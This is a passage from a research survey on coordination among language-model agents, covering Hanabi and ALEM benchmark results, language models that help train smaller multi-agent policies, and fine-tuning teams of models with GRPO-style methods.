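Ramesh and colleagues tested much stronger models, though most date from the first half of 2025. Every team consisted of copies of one model. Each model played ten fixed deals with each team size from two to five, giving 40 games per scaffold. The study used partial scoring, so a team that lost its last life kept its points. On each turn, the model chose from a numbered list of legal moves and rated every move between −1 and 1.

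Ramesh and colleagues tested all 17 models with two scaffolds, Watson and Sherlock, and the four best with a third, Mycroft.

| Scaffold | What the program supplies | What the model must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | The visible cards, stacks and discards, and what the clues directly revealed about each card | What the clues rule out |
| Sherlock | The same, plus the colours and ranks that each card could still have according to past clues, and advice on strategy | How likely each possibility is, given the discards and visible cards |
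| Mycroft | The visible state, direct clues about the player's own cards, and the model's record of its previous turn | What every player can know about their own hand |

Suppose a player holds a yellow 2 and a red 5, and a teammate points out the red card. Watson's prompt states that the second card is red. Sherlock's also states that the first card can't be red. With Mycroft, the player has to draw that conclusion, write it down and keep track of which card it applies to when cards change position after a play or discard.

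Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally scored above 13 out of 25 even with Watson. The other models scored below 10. With Sherlock, Grok-3-mini had the highest averages in three-player games (18.0) and four-player games (17.4). OpenAI's o3 scored half a point higher than Grok-3-mini with two players, and o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 0.2 points higher with five.

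Sherlock's extra help raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by 2.7 points on average, but o4-mini's by only 0.6. All but one of the non-reasoning models did worse with it. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score fell by 4.1 points and the GPT-4.1 models' by 2.4. The request to calculate probabilities seems to have confused these models, and many of them lost their lives earlier in the game. The exception, Mistral Medium 3, had played so badly with Watson that it may have known too little about Hanabi.

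A smaller experiment suggests that listing the remaining possibilities helps more when the prompt explains how to use the lists. Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. It averaged 14.5 points with the prompt from SPIN-Bench, an earlier benchmark that reported far lower scores for some of the same models. Removing the lists of possible colours and ranks raised the average to 15.4. The Sherlock prompt, which restored the lists and added an instruction to calculate probabilities from them, raised it to 16.1. These differences come from a single deal, but they fit the idea that the model wasn't using the lists until the prompt explained how.

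### When the model keeps track itself

The four strongest models all lost points when they had to track the state themselves. Averaged over the team sizes, Grok-3-mini's score fell from about 17.0 with Sherlock to 14.9 with Mycroft, and o4-mini's fell from about 15.0 to 11.3. Gemini 2.5 Pro also lost about 3.7 points, while o3 lost only 1.2.

Ramesh and colleagues checked the records that Grok-3-mini and o4-mini kept in five five-player games by having o4-mini compare them with the engine's correct record. Grok-3-mini's records got an overall rating of 0.46 and o4-mini's got 0.25. Grok-3-mini also scored higher in the games. o4-mini was grading its own records as well as Grok-3-mini's, though it could see the correct answers. Both ratings are low, so players in these games often chose moves based on false beliefs about what their teammates knew.

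More computation could make up for a weak prompt, but it did little for a strong one. Grok-3-mini produced five suggestions for each move and picked the best. With Watson, the weaker prompt, this added about 1.5 points in games with three to five players and nothing with two. With Sherlock, the stronger prompt, the average gain was 0.1 because the five suggestions tended to be nearly identical. Giving five helpers different jobs, such as finding safe discards or interpreting past moves, added about another point in five-player games. Both methods call the model six times per move. The helper that interpreted past moves was left out of two-player games because its guesses made the results erratic, with one score of 23 and several below 10.

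Agents built for Hanabi still do better than language models. The best ones, which search ahead during play, score more than 23 in self-play, and R3D2 also outscores the language models in self-play. The language models' scores fall less between two and five players than R3D2's cross-play scores do, so Ramesh and colleagues suggest that language models may be more robust to changes in team size. But the language models were playing with their own copies, so the fairer comparison is with R3D2's self-play scores, which fall much less than its cross-play scores.

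For a human baseline, the researchers collected 80,699 results logged on BoardGameGeek, a board game website. With Sherlock, the best language models reached about the 25th percentile of these results. Experienced players score between about 18 and 23. People may be more likely to log games that went well, which would make the typical player look stronger than they are.

### How ALEM separates coordination from survival

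A Hanabi score combines everything a player does, so a model that scores 15 could be poor at interpreting clues, careless with its lives or unable to remember what happened. ALEM scores work that one agent can do separately from work that requires coordination, which makes it easier to see which kind of work the model does badly.

Any tree, ore vein, building site or monster may turn out to need coordination, and ALEM assigns these requirements anew in each episode. There are three main types:

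- In a handover, one agent starts a task and another must finish it within a few steps.
- In a soft synchronous task, an agent may succeed alone, but several agents acting at once earn a bonus.
- In a hard synchronous task, nobody gets anything unless enough agents act in the same step.

For most synchronous tasks, the agents have to stand on different sides of the target, face it and choose the same action. An agent in the wrong position may hit a teammate. Agents also depend on one another over longer periods because each role has its own strengths. For example, foragers are better at collecting water, and miners are better at making pickaxes.

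A single parameter, α, controls how hard these tasks are to carry out, without changing the map or the number of opportunities to coordinate.

| | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a joint task needs all three agents | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Time limit for a handover | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |
| Chance of failing a soft task alone | 30% | 60% | 90% |
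| Chance that a non-specialist succeeds at a specialist's action | 70% | 40% | 10% |

The 93 achievements are worth up to 376 points, with 159 for coordination and 217 for all other tasks, called base tasks. An achievement counts once per episode, whichever agent unlocks it. On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the coordination points (about 28) and 13.8% of the base points (about 30), for a total of about 58 out of 376, or 15.4%.

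### Gemini, GPT-5.4 and the reference teams

The table shows selected results from Tessera and colleagues as percentages of the available reward. The MARL rows give the best of four training methods at each training budget.

| Team | Coordination, Easy | Coordination, Hard | Base tasks, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.0 | 17.5 | 13.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.6 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
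| Gemma 4 26B | 7.3 | 9.5 | 5.9 |
| Average of all 13 language models | 6.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| MARL, 100 million steps | 20.0 | 5.6 | 12.2 |
| MARL, 1 billion steps | 22.0 | 17.6 | 13.6 |
| Scripted team that sees everything | 36.5 | 17.0 | 7.3 |
| Three people, one session each | 28.3 | 18.9 | 24.4 |

Without any training on ALEM, Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well on Hard as agents trained for a billion steps. With more training, those agents would probably pull ahead. When Tessera and colleagues extended one MARL method's training to 3 billion steps, its total score on Hard reached about 18%, and its coordination score was still rising at the end. The trained networks are public in alem-world's *Alem RL Baselines*, so researchers can compare newer language models with the same teams.

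GPT-5.4 came second among the language models on base tasks but well behind much smaller models on coordination. Its agents traded more than any other team, 48.9 times per evaluation compared with Gemini's 29.3, but revived fallen teammates only half as often as Gemini's did. Handing over wood at a teammate's request is a simple exchange that works at any distance, whereas felling a tree that needs three agents requires them to agree on the tree, take up the right positions and act in the same step.

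Timing seems to be a large part of the difficulty. Language models did better on handovers than on hard synchronous tasks, where Gemini scored highest with 18% of the available reward and the next-best models earned 9%.

The average language model did no better on Easy than on Hard, while the trained and scripted teams did much worse on Hard. Tessera and colleagues think most language models coordinate too rarely for the difficulty setting to matter, since a shorter time limit makes no difference to a team that never starts the handover.

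The human result comes from a rough pilot. Three of ALEM's designers played one session on Easy and one on Hard, taking turns at a shared keyboard and talking freely. They had no practice round, but they already knew ALEM far better than a newcomer would. On Easy, all three characters died after 478 steps. The team stopped the Hard session after 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, with everyone alive and 22.1% of the total reward. That was more than any agent earned on Hard, and it took fewer steps than Gemini's episodes, which averaged about 1,100. But the lead came almost entirely from base tasks. On coordination, the people were only 1.4 points ahead of Gemini, a difference too small to establish from a single session.

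Another test measured how playing in a team affected performance on base tasks. Gemma 4 31B earned 12.8% of the base reward when it played alone, 11.4% with teammates, 10.1% when the roles also had different strengths, and 7.3% in the full game on Hard. The agents may simply have got in one another's way, but some of the last drop could have come from the coordination rules and cues in the prompt, which may have led Gemma to spend time on joint tasks instead of base tasks. Without those rules and cues, it scored 10.1% on base tasks in the full game.

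### Removing messages, notes and reasoning

Tessera and colleagues removed parts of the scaffold one at a time on Hard to find out which ones matter. Gemini's API doesn't let users turn reasoning off, so they used its lowest reasoning setting.

| Scaffold | Gemini: coordination | Gemini: base | Gemma 4 31B: coordination | Gemma 4 31B: base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 17.5 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 7.3 |
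| Without messages | 5.3 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Without notes | 13.1 | 13.6 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| With less or no reasoning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by more than two thirds and Gemma's by more than half. Base scores changed much less, and Gemma's rose slightly. This is consistent with agents using messages mainly to arrange joint actions. Gemini's messages dealt with timing more often than Gemma's (36% compared with 22%, across all difficulties), which may help explain Gemini's higher score. Gemini's messages also dealt more often with shared targets and with who should do what, but on Hard alone those two differences were too small to be reliable.

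The value of notes depended on what the model wrote in them. Gemini tended to plan ahead, and about 69% of its notes contained an ordered plan, compared with 33% of Gemma's. In one note, Gemini's warrior planned to finish a handover on turn 9, move west on turn 10 and deliver wood on turn 11, by which time it expected the forager to have asked for some. Gemma usually summarised its position and surroundings, much of which the next prompt would include anyway. Neither model wrote much about past failures, although notes were the only way to remember anything from more than eight turns earlier.

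Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the messages and plans without being shown which model had written them. It comes from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that model's style may have been easier for it to interpret. No human coders checked its classifications.

Reasoning was the only part whose removal lowered both scores for both models. Without it, Gemini's notes shrank from 207 characters to 69 on average, and its turn-by-turn plans almost disappeared. Gemma's scores fell even though it started to reason in its notes, which grew from 153 characters to 228. In one note, after trying to walk west five times, it worked out that a construction site was blocking its path.

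### What pretrained knowledge contributes

Both studies show that pretrained knowledge can replace a lot of practice. Ramesh and colleagues trained agents with a standard MARL method on 64,000 Hanabi games for each team size. These agents never averaged more than 8.8 points over any stretch of 6,400 games, while reasoning models scored above 13 without any training by the researchers. Specialised agents eventually overtake the language models, but they typically need tens of millions of games to do so.

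ALEM's construction tasks are an even clearer example. To build a forge, a team has to collect ten stone, three iron and two coal, which first requires a series of better pickaxes. Sometimes several agents must then meet at the site and build in the same step. The agents trained for a billion steps earned none of the construction reward. Trial and error rarely completes such a long sequence, and agents get no reward to learn from until they complete it. Gemini earned 7%, probably because it could read the recipe and plan backwards from it. No other language model earned more than 2%, so pretrained knowledge was far from enough.

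It is hard to tell whether models have learned to coordinate in general or have only picked up how to coordinate in a particular game from training text. A model that gives a sensible clue in Hanabi may be reasoning about its partner or following a strategy guide it was trained on, and the score is the same either way.

ALEM's coordination rules are new, which makes them a better test. On Hard, Gemma 4 31B earned almost no coordination reward (0.7%) when the prompt gave only the Craftax rules, but 8.8% when it also explained how joint actions work and pointed out where they were needed. The model could therefore use written instructions for an unfamiliar kind of teamwork, but rarely discovered it without them. Tessera and colleagues added the explanation and the reminders together, so it isn't clear whether an explanation at the start would have been enough. This matters outside benchmarks,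 where tasks rarely come with a label stating how many agents they need.

Hanabi requires players to remember more than ALEM does. In Hanabi, a clue from ten turns ago may be the only evidence that a card is safe to play, and all four models lost points when they had to keep track of such clues themselves. In ALEM, most of what an agent needs is visible or appears in the last eight turns, and Gemma performed almost as well without its notes. A scaffold that works well in one game may therefore be a poor choice for another, even with the same model.

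Copies of the same model also have an advantage as teammates, because the same training text may lead them to the same plan or the same reading of a vague message. Every mixed team that Tessera and colleagues tried earned less coordination reward than its members averaged when teamed with copies of themselves.

Neither study covers the leading models of December 2026. ALEM's two strongest language models came out in February and March that year, and Tessera and colleagues tested no Claude models. Newer models would probably do better in both games. How much better they would coordinate is hard to predict from their general ability, since larger models did not consistently coordinate better in ALEM. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, earned 4.2% of the coordination reward on Hard, the same as GPT-5.4 and less than Qwen3.5 with 9 billion.

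## Using a language model to help a smaller policy learn

A text agent can spend thousands of tokens on one Hanabi move, which is far too slow and expensive for a robot that has to adjust its course continuously. *LAMARL* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds that robots in a swarm usually have little computing power, and that a language model may respond differently to the same input. Some actions are also hard to put into words, such as the continuous joint angles of a robot arm (Hu and Sadigh, 2023, *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*).

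Code agents avoid these problems by writing the whole policy in advance. A language model can also help a smaller network learn its own policy, and usually isn't used after training. It can write the reward, propose which agents should attend to each other, assign subgoals or roles, or suggest actions that training may override. Each adds something ordinary training lacks, such as feedback on partial progress. A few lines of hand-written code might add the same thing, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the language model's knowledge was useful.

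### Writing the reward

A team in the cooking game Overcooked earns no reward until it delivers a soup, so untrained agents have little to learn from. Designers can add smaller rewards for useful steps, called reward shaping, but agents may then collect them without delivering a soup, for example by hoarding ingredients.

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, had a language model write these extra rewards as short programs. In training, agent i receives

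r̃ᵢ = r + λpᵢ

where r is the team's real reward, pᵢ is the program's reward for that agent, and λ is a fixed weight. The language model wrote four programs in each of two rounds, and each program trained a new team from scratch. Between rounds, the model received the results, along with measures such as how evenly each program had rewarded the two cooks. The researchers chose the best team by its real score alone. If a program encouraged hoarding, its own rewards would rise while the number of soups stayed low, and it would lose.

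| Kitchen | Real reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The proportional gains were largest in the two kitchens where cooks must hand over ingredients or keep out of each other's way. But the experiments included no comparison with a hand-written bonus, such as a point for each onion placed in a pot, which would also provide early feedback. The search had eight chances to produce a good team, and the reported spread is across evaluation games, not repeated training runs, so luck could explain part of the gain.

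Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*, did compare their method with hand-written rewards for each agent, and report faster learning and higher returns. Their language model compares pairs of situations from one agent's point of view and picks the one that is better for the team. A network learns a score σ from these choices, and the agent's reward is the change in its score:

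rᵢ = σ(oᵢ′) − σ(oᵢ)

An agent that picks up an onion and puts it back gains and then loses the same amount of reward, so it can't profit from repeating the cycle. Inconsistent answers from the language model do little harm because they shrink the difference in score between two situations. If the model prefers one situation nine times out of ten, the best-fitting difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. At six times out of ten it is about 0.4, and at five it is zero. A mistake that the model makes every time would still produce a misleading reward.

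Keeping the real reward in the formula may matter a great deal. In *YOLO-MARL* (Zhuang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), agents in a foraging game scored close to zero when they were trained only on a reward function written by a language model. Four rounds of revision based on the training results didn't help. Reward functions written by language models have worked better for single robots. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes Eureka, in which GPT-4's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, but those tasks didn't involve dividing credit among teammates.

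### Proposing which agents should attend to each other

A coordination graph links agents whose decisions depend on one another. Designers usually draw it by hand, link agents that are close together, or let a network learn the links. Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026), in *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, had small language models propose it instead:

1. A hand-written function turns each agent's observation into a short description, such as its role and what is nearby.
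2. The language model reads all the descriptions and returns a matrix of numbers between 0 and 1. A higher number means that two agents should coordinate more closely.
3. A program makes the matrix symmetric, scales each row to add up to 1, and then adds 1 to each agent's weight on itself.
4. A graph neural network uses these weights to mix the agents' features.
5. The mixed features go into QMIX, a standard MARL method that estimates a value for each agent's actions and combines the estimates into one value for the team.

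If hⱼ holds agent j's features and Aᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, each layer of the graph network computes

hᵢ′ = f(W Σⱼ Aᵢⱼhⱼ)

where W contains learned weights and f is a simple nonlinear function. Suppose the model gives agent 1 a weight of 0.6 on agent 2, 0.2 on agent 3 and none on itself. After scaling, agent 1's input to the first layer is h₁ + 0.75h₂ + 0.25h₃. The network has two such layers. The language model proposes a new matrix at the start of each episode, so it stays out of individual decisions but is still part of the system.

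The tests used four tasks from the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, a simple two-dimensional world. In Push, agents move a heavy object together. In Speaker-Listener, only one agent knows the target, and only its partner can move. In Reference, each agent knows only the other's target. In Adversary, a team heads for a target while an opponent tries to catch its members. The table shows average returns and standard deviations over five training runs, and higher returns are better.

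| Method | Push | Speaker-Listener | Reference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL: agents learn separately | −10.9 ± 0.3 | −27.8 ± 1.1 | −37.0 ± 1.3 | 32.1 ± 1.1 |
| VDN: adds up the agents' values | −13.7 ± 0.4 | −27.9 ± 2.4 | −39.6 ± 1.5 | 15.2 ± 4.5 |
| QMIX | −12.8 ± 0.3 | −18.6 ± 0.8 | −29.9 ± 1.8 | 6.4 ± 4.3 |
| DCG: fixed graph | −8.6 ± 0.5 | −21.2 ± 1.4 | −28.2 ± 0.3 | 38.8 ± 1.3 |
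| DICG: learned graph | −10.2 ± 0.1 | −23.2 ± 3.2 | −35.1 ± 0.1 | 34.3 ± 1.1 |
| Language model's graph | −8.3 ± 0.3 | −16.9 ± 2.4 | −34.4 ± 0.8 | 62.9 ± 8.6 |

Only the gain in Adversary is clearly larger than the spread between runs. The leads in Push and Speaker-Listener are small, and the method came third in Reference, behind DCG and QMIX.

The language model may have contributed little even to the Adversary result. The graph network passes information between teammates, whereas ordinary QMIX agents act on their own observations. Gupta and colleagues did not run the same network with random weights, equal weights or weights based on distance, so the benefit of the proposed graph remains unknown. In the two-agent tasks, the model's choice of weights makes almost no difference, because if it gives the agents no weight on themselves, scaling turns any positive weight on the partner into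 1.

In a comparison of five language models, all five led to scores between 59.6 and 62.9 in Adversary, even the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters. Either a very small model can choose good links, or the choice hardly matters in this task. In Push, the smallest model's graphs led to a score of −19.0, worse than every baseline. A bad graph can therefore harm performance, and only the low score would reveal it. The main results come from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which did best of the five on every task.

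Gupta and colleagues expect simpler graphs to be enough when distance is a good guide to who should coordinate, or when the agents are interchangeable.

### Assigning subgoals and roles

In the foraging game that Zhuang and colleagues used, two agents must collect each piece of food together. Before training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program that assigns each agent a target, such as a piece of food. During training, agents earn a bonus for actions that fit their assignment and a penalty for those that don't, in addition to the game's own reward. Using the language model cost less than a dollar per environment, and the trained agents need neither the model nor the program.

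After 2 million training steps, QMIX's average return was 0.78 with the assignments and 0.38 without them. For another method, MADDPG, it was 0.44 with them and 0.32 without. MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO, reached 0.99 either way but learned much faster with the assignments, with a return of 0.93 after 200,000 steps instead of 0.31. In a second game, where three or four agents spread out to cover landmarks, the gains ranged from 2% to 18%.

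Three separately generated programs gave similar benefits, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky answer. A programmer could quickly write a rule that sends both agents to the same nearby food, but the study doesn't compare the programs with such a rule. *SCOPE* (2025) makes this kind of comparison for a single agent in a text game, where a language model's subgoals did about 2% worse than hand-written ones. Vague subgoals lowered performance only slightly if they still fitted the game, but subgoals that no longer matched it could mislead the agent.

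*Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier system that uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to divide a goal into one subgoal per agent. A trained policy carries out the individual steps, and the language model makes a new plan during play if a subgoal fails. In Overcooked's Forced Coordination kitchen, the system came close to the best previous result with about 10% of the training data.

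### Suggesting actions to robots

The robots in LAMARL have to fill a shape, such as a letter, evenly and without colliding. Each robot sees only its surroundings, has no assigned place, and chooses a force with two continuous components. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote a reward function and a prior policy, which suggests an action in every situation. The reward is 1 if a robot is inside the shape, is clear of its neighbours and has met a condition for exploring free space, and 0 otherwise. The prior policy sums three forces: one towards the shape, one away from close neighbours, and one that matches the neighbours' movement.

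Training then adjusts the robot's policy to maximise

Q(o, a) − α(a − a_prior)²

where Q is the expected return, a_prior is the suggested action, and α sets how strongly the suggestion counts. Suppose that Q is −(a − 3)² in one direction, so the best force is 3, while the prior suggests 1. With α = 1, the policy settles on a force of 2. With α = 0.1, it settles on about 2.8.

In simulations with 30 robots and all 26 letters, LAMARL covered 58.4% of the target area on average. A hand-designed controller covered 58.2%, and robots trained with a hand-written reward covered 56.3%. The robots trained with the hand-written reward also lacked a prior policy, so this comparison doesn't show that o1-preview wrote the better reward. Tests with eight real robots gave similar results.

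For the letter R, training took 720 episodes with the prior policy and 1,360 without it. Across all letters, the prior policy made training about 1.9 times as fast, which Zhu and colleagues report as an improvement of 185.9%. For L and T, robots trained on the language model's reward alone still collided and spaced themselves unevenly after 4,000 episodes.

Much of the necessary knowledge came from people. With the full prompt, o1-preview produced usable functions in 68.5% of 200 trials. This fell to 40% without the guiding questions in the prompt, and to 2.5% without the ready-made helper functions. An engineer who could write those helper functions could probably also write the three forces, but the study didn't test a hand-written prior. Because some trials fail, a person or another call to the model also has to check the functions before training.

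### Teaching a convention from an instruction

Hu and Sadigh's method, instructed RL, uses a prior to choose between conventions. Their simplest example is a game with five balls, some worth 1 point and the rest −1. Alice sees the values and says a number. Bob, who can't see them, either takes a ball or quits. Any ball he takes is put back with a value of −1. Self-play can settle on any code linking Alice's numbers to Bob's choices, but most people would expect Bob to take the ball Alice names and to quit when she repeats a number.

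Bob's instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner". A language model uses it to assign a probability to each of his actions, and Bob chooses

a = argmax [Q(τ, a) + λ log p_LLM(a | τ, instruction)]

where τ is what he has observed and λ sets the weight of the prior. If several actions have equal expected returns, the prior decides between them. If the returns differ enough, the reward wins. Suppose Alice repeats a number, and the model considers taking that ball 12 times as likely as quitting. With λ = 0.25, the prior favours taking it by 0.25 × ln 12, or about 0.62. Taking the ball costs a point, so Bob quits. The language model in this experiment, GPT-J, couldn't work out when to quit, but Bob learned it from the reward. All ten training runs ended with the intuitive convention.

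Hu and Sadigh trained one Hanabi agent to treat colour clues as a signal to play a card, and another to treat rank clues that way. GPT-3.5 answered yes-or-no questions about whether each action fitted the instruction, given the partner's last move. The researchers stored the answers before training, and the whole project cost about $200 in API fees. The agents scored 23.8 and 23.9 in self-play, compared with 24.0 for ordinary Q-learning, so following an instruction barely lowered their scores.

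Ten people then played with the agents under strict scoring. They averaged 18.7 points when they could read the agent's instruction, 7.8 when they couldn't, and 9.8 with the ordinary agent. The instructed agents were therefore easier to play with only when people knew the convention. A written description of the ordinary agent's habits might have helped too, but Hu and Sadigh didn't test one. Their method has the advantage of producing a convention simple enough to describe in a few sentences.

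The researchers tested whether the prior required a language model. A short set of hand-written rules gave exactly the same answers as GPT-3.5, so the model was useful for turning an instruction into a prior without programming, rather than for its knowledge of Hanabi. A simpler instruction led to errors in about 3% of answers, but the resulting agents still played almost perfectly with those trained on the correct prior. When the researchers flipped answers at random, agents tolerated error rates of 10% to 15%, but above that their cross-play scores with correctly trained agents fell.

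### What a new task requires

None of these methods has produced a team that can move to a new game without new prompts or code. The table shows what people have to supply each time.

| Method | Work for a new task |
|---|---|
| Urgun and Gungor | A task description and a list of the signals that the simulator provides |
| Gupta and colleagues | A function that describes each agent's observations in words |
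| Zhuang and colleagues | A task description, code that explains the game state, and a way to match targets with actions |
| Zhu and colleagues | Changes to the guiding questions and helper functions |
| Hu and Sadigh | An instruction, and wording for the observations and actions |

Li and colleagues automated some of this work. Their language model wrote a manual for each game from the source text of the paper describing it, and used the game's code to translate states into words. The model still needed a few worked examples, and the agents still had to train.

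Changes within a task can be easier to handle than a new convention. LAMARL trained on randomly chosen shapes, so its robots could form different letters without a new prompt for each one. But when Hu and Sadigh gave a fully trained, ordinary Hanabi agent the colour prior, its score with the colour-clue agent rose only from 21.9 to 22.0, and its self-play score fell.

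## Fine-tuning language models to work together

When a language model writes a reward function or proposes a graph, only the smaller network learns. Fine-tuning trains the language model further so that its replies fit better with its partners' replies. Reinforcement learning already improves single models at maths and coding, where a program can check the answer, but this kind of feedback is harder to use when training a team.

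Suppose one model writes a helper function, another writes the main function that calls it, and the combined program fails its tests. The failure comes after hundreds of tokens from two models, and it isn't enough to tell whether the helper was wrong or the main function misused it. This is the problem of credit assignment, or working out which agents, and which of their actions, earned the reward.

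### Group-relative policy optimisation

To judge whether a reward is good, a training method needs to know what reward to expect. PPO gets this estimate from a critic, which has to learn alongside the model. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, needs no critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each reward with the group's average. Liao, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *MARFT*, give the advantage of attempt i in a group of G attempts as

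Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose a coding team attempts one problem four times, and its reward is the share of tests the program passes. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.28.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.41 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.41 |

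Training then makes every token in attempt 1 more likely and every token in attempt 4 less likely, while the two average attempts push in neither direction. If all four attempts earned the same reward, the team would learn nothing from the problem. In full, GRPO maximises

J = E[(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ {min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β KL(π‖π_ref)}]

Here |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in attempt i, and ρ is the current probability of token t divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. With ε = 0.2, there is no further incentive to raise the probability of a token from a good attempt once it has risen by 20%. The KL term measures how much the model differs from a reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for that difference.

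### One reward for two models

*LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAGRPO, an extension of GRPO to teams. It treats the team as a Dec-POMDP, with prompts as observations and replies as actions. Each model has its own weights and sees only its own prompts and replies. The models share the reward, and therefore the advantage.

MAGRPO subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the example, both models receive +0.4 for attempt 1 and −0.4 for attempt 4. Training therefore makes the helper function in attempt 4 less likely, even if that function was flawless.

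Over many attempts, such mistakes tend to average out. Suppose two models each get their function right half the time, independently, and the program works only if both functions are right. The team succeeds in one attempt out of four, so relative to the average, a success has an advantage of 0.75 and a failure −0.25. A correct helper function leads to success half the time and has an average advantage of +0.25, while a wrong one always gets −0.25. With five such models, the gap between a right and a wrong function shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.06, and the team needs far more attempts to detect it. Amato identifies the method as an older decentralised policy gradient that uses the group average as its baseline.

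Giving each model its own reward would make it clearer how much each contributed, but it could also give the models conflicting incentives. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a team earns 10 if both agents choose the first option, 7 if only one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose a designer splits the 10 equally but gives 6 of the 7 to the agent that chose the second option and 1 to its partner. Either agent can then raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching from the first option to the second, which lowers the team's total by 3. With a shared reward, neither agent would gain by switching.

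### What the trained pairs learned

Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, each with 3 billion parameters. One wrote a helper function, and the other wrote the main function without seeing the helper. The reward depended on correct structure and syntax and the share of tests passed, with a bonus if the main function properly used the helper. The problems came from HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming tasks, and CoopHumanEval, a set that Liu and colleagues built from tasks that two agents can sensibly divide. The table shows the percentage of tests passed.

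| Method | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion parameters | 64.8 | 63.4 |
| The same model after GRPO training | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Untrained pair, working in parallel | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Untrained pair, main agent reads the helper | 56.4 | 55.2 |
| MAGRPO pair, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO pair, further turn after error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Comparing the one-turn pair with the untrained parallel pair gives the fairest measure of the training, because neither pair can communicate. Training added 19 points on HumanEval and 31 on CoopHumanEval. The one-turn pair beat the trained single model by 4.5 points on CoopHumanEval but lost to it on HumanEval. The higher scores in the last row are harder to credit to cooperation, because the single model got no error reports or chance to correct its work.

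The pair also lost some of its advantage when each system had ten attempts at each problem. On HumanEval, the untrained single model produced at least one fully correct program for 83.9% of problems, compared with 71.0% for the one-turn pair. On CoopHumanEval, both did so for about 81%.

The trained main agents often wrote backup logic in case the helper failed, or added small extras around its result. Some acted as coordinators and gave the helper a definite part of the problem, but their programs had more errors. A backup is sensible when an agent can't see its partner's work, but it also means the program can pass when the helper contributes little. A high score for using the helper therefore doesn't prove that the agents divided the work usefully.

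In a writing task, two Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion parameters each summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. Training raised their return from 23.2% of the maximum to 94.5%. But the reward measured only the lengths of the summaries, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words such as "therefore". The higher return is therefore little evidence that the summaries were accurate. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) instead trains the team with a reward model learned from comparisons between the team's outputs.

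### Teams whose members take turns

In MARFT, each model reads what the models before it have written. A two-agent team has a planner and a solver. A three-agent team adds a verifier to check the answer, and a four-agent team also has an agent that reflects on the answer before the verifier checks it. Liao and colleagues base the method on the advantage decomposition behind the Multi-Agent Transformer, so each model's update accounts for its predecessors' replies. The team shares one critic.

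The critic can also estimate a value after every token, although the reward comes only when the last agent has finished. Discounting the reward at every token would favour short replies. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a reward 500 tokens away would count for less than 1% of its value, so Liao and colleagues discount between turns but not within them.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters on maths and ones with 3 billion on coding. They trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights about 2% of a model's size. The agents either shared one adapter or had one each. For comparison, the researchers trained the same teams with independent PPO, in which every agent has its own critic.

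| Two-agent team | MATH500 | DeepCoder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 43.2 | 45.3 |
| Independent PPO | 49.5 | 47.0 |
| MARFT, shared adapter | 52.0 | 52.7 |
| MARFT, separate adapters | 51.2 | 50.0 |

Both versions of MARFT scored higher than independent PPO in all 24 combinations of benchmark and team size. On the maths problems, however, independent PPO already accounted for most of the gain over prompting. Each score comes from a single training run, and Liao and colleagues don't report the spread. They also didn't train a single agent in the same way for comparison, so the results don't show that a trained team is better than one trained agent. Extra agents helped on DeepCoder, where the shared-adapter team's score rose to 57.0 with four members, but not on MATH500, where it fell to 50.6.

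When Liao and colleagues replaced the team's role descriptions with generic prompts, training rewards were higher for most of the run. They suggest this is because a general-purpose model has to adapt to a narrow role before it can improve at the task.

### Comparing like with like

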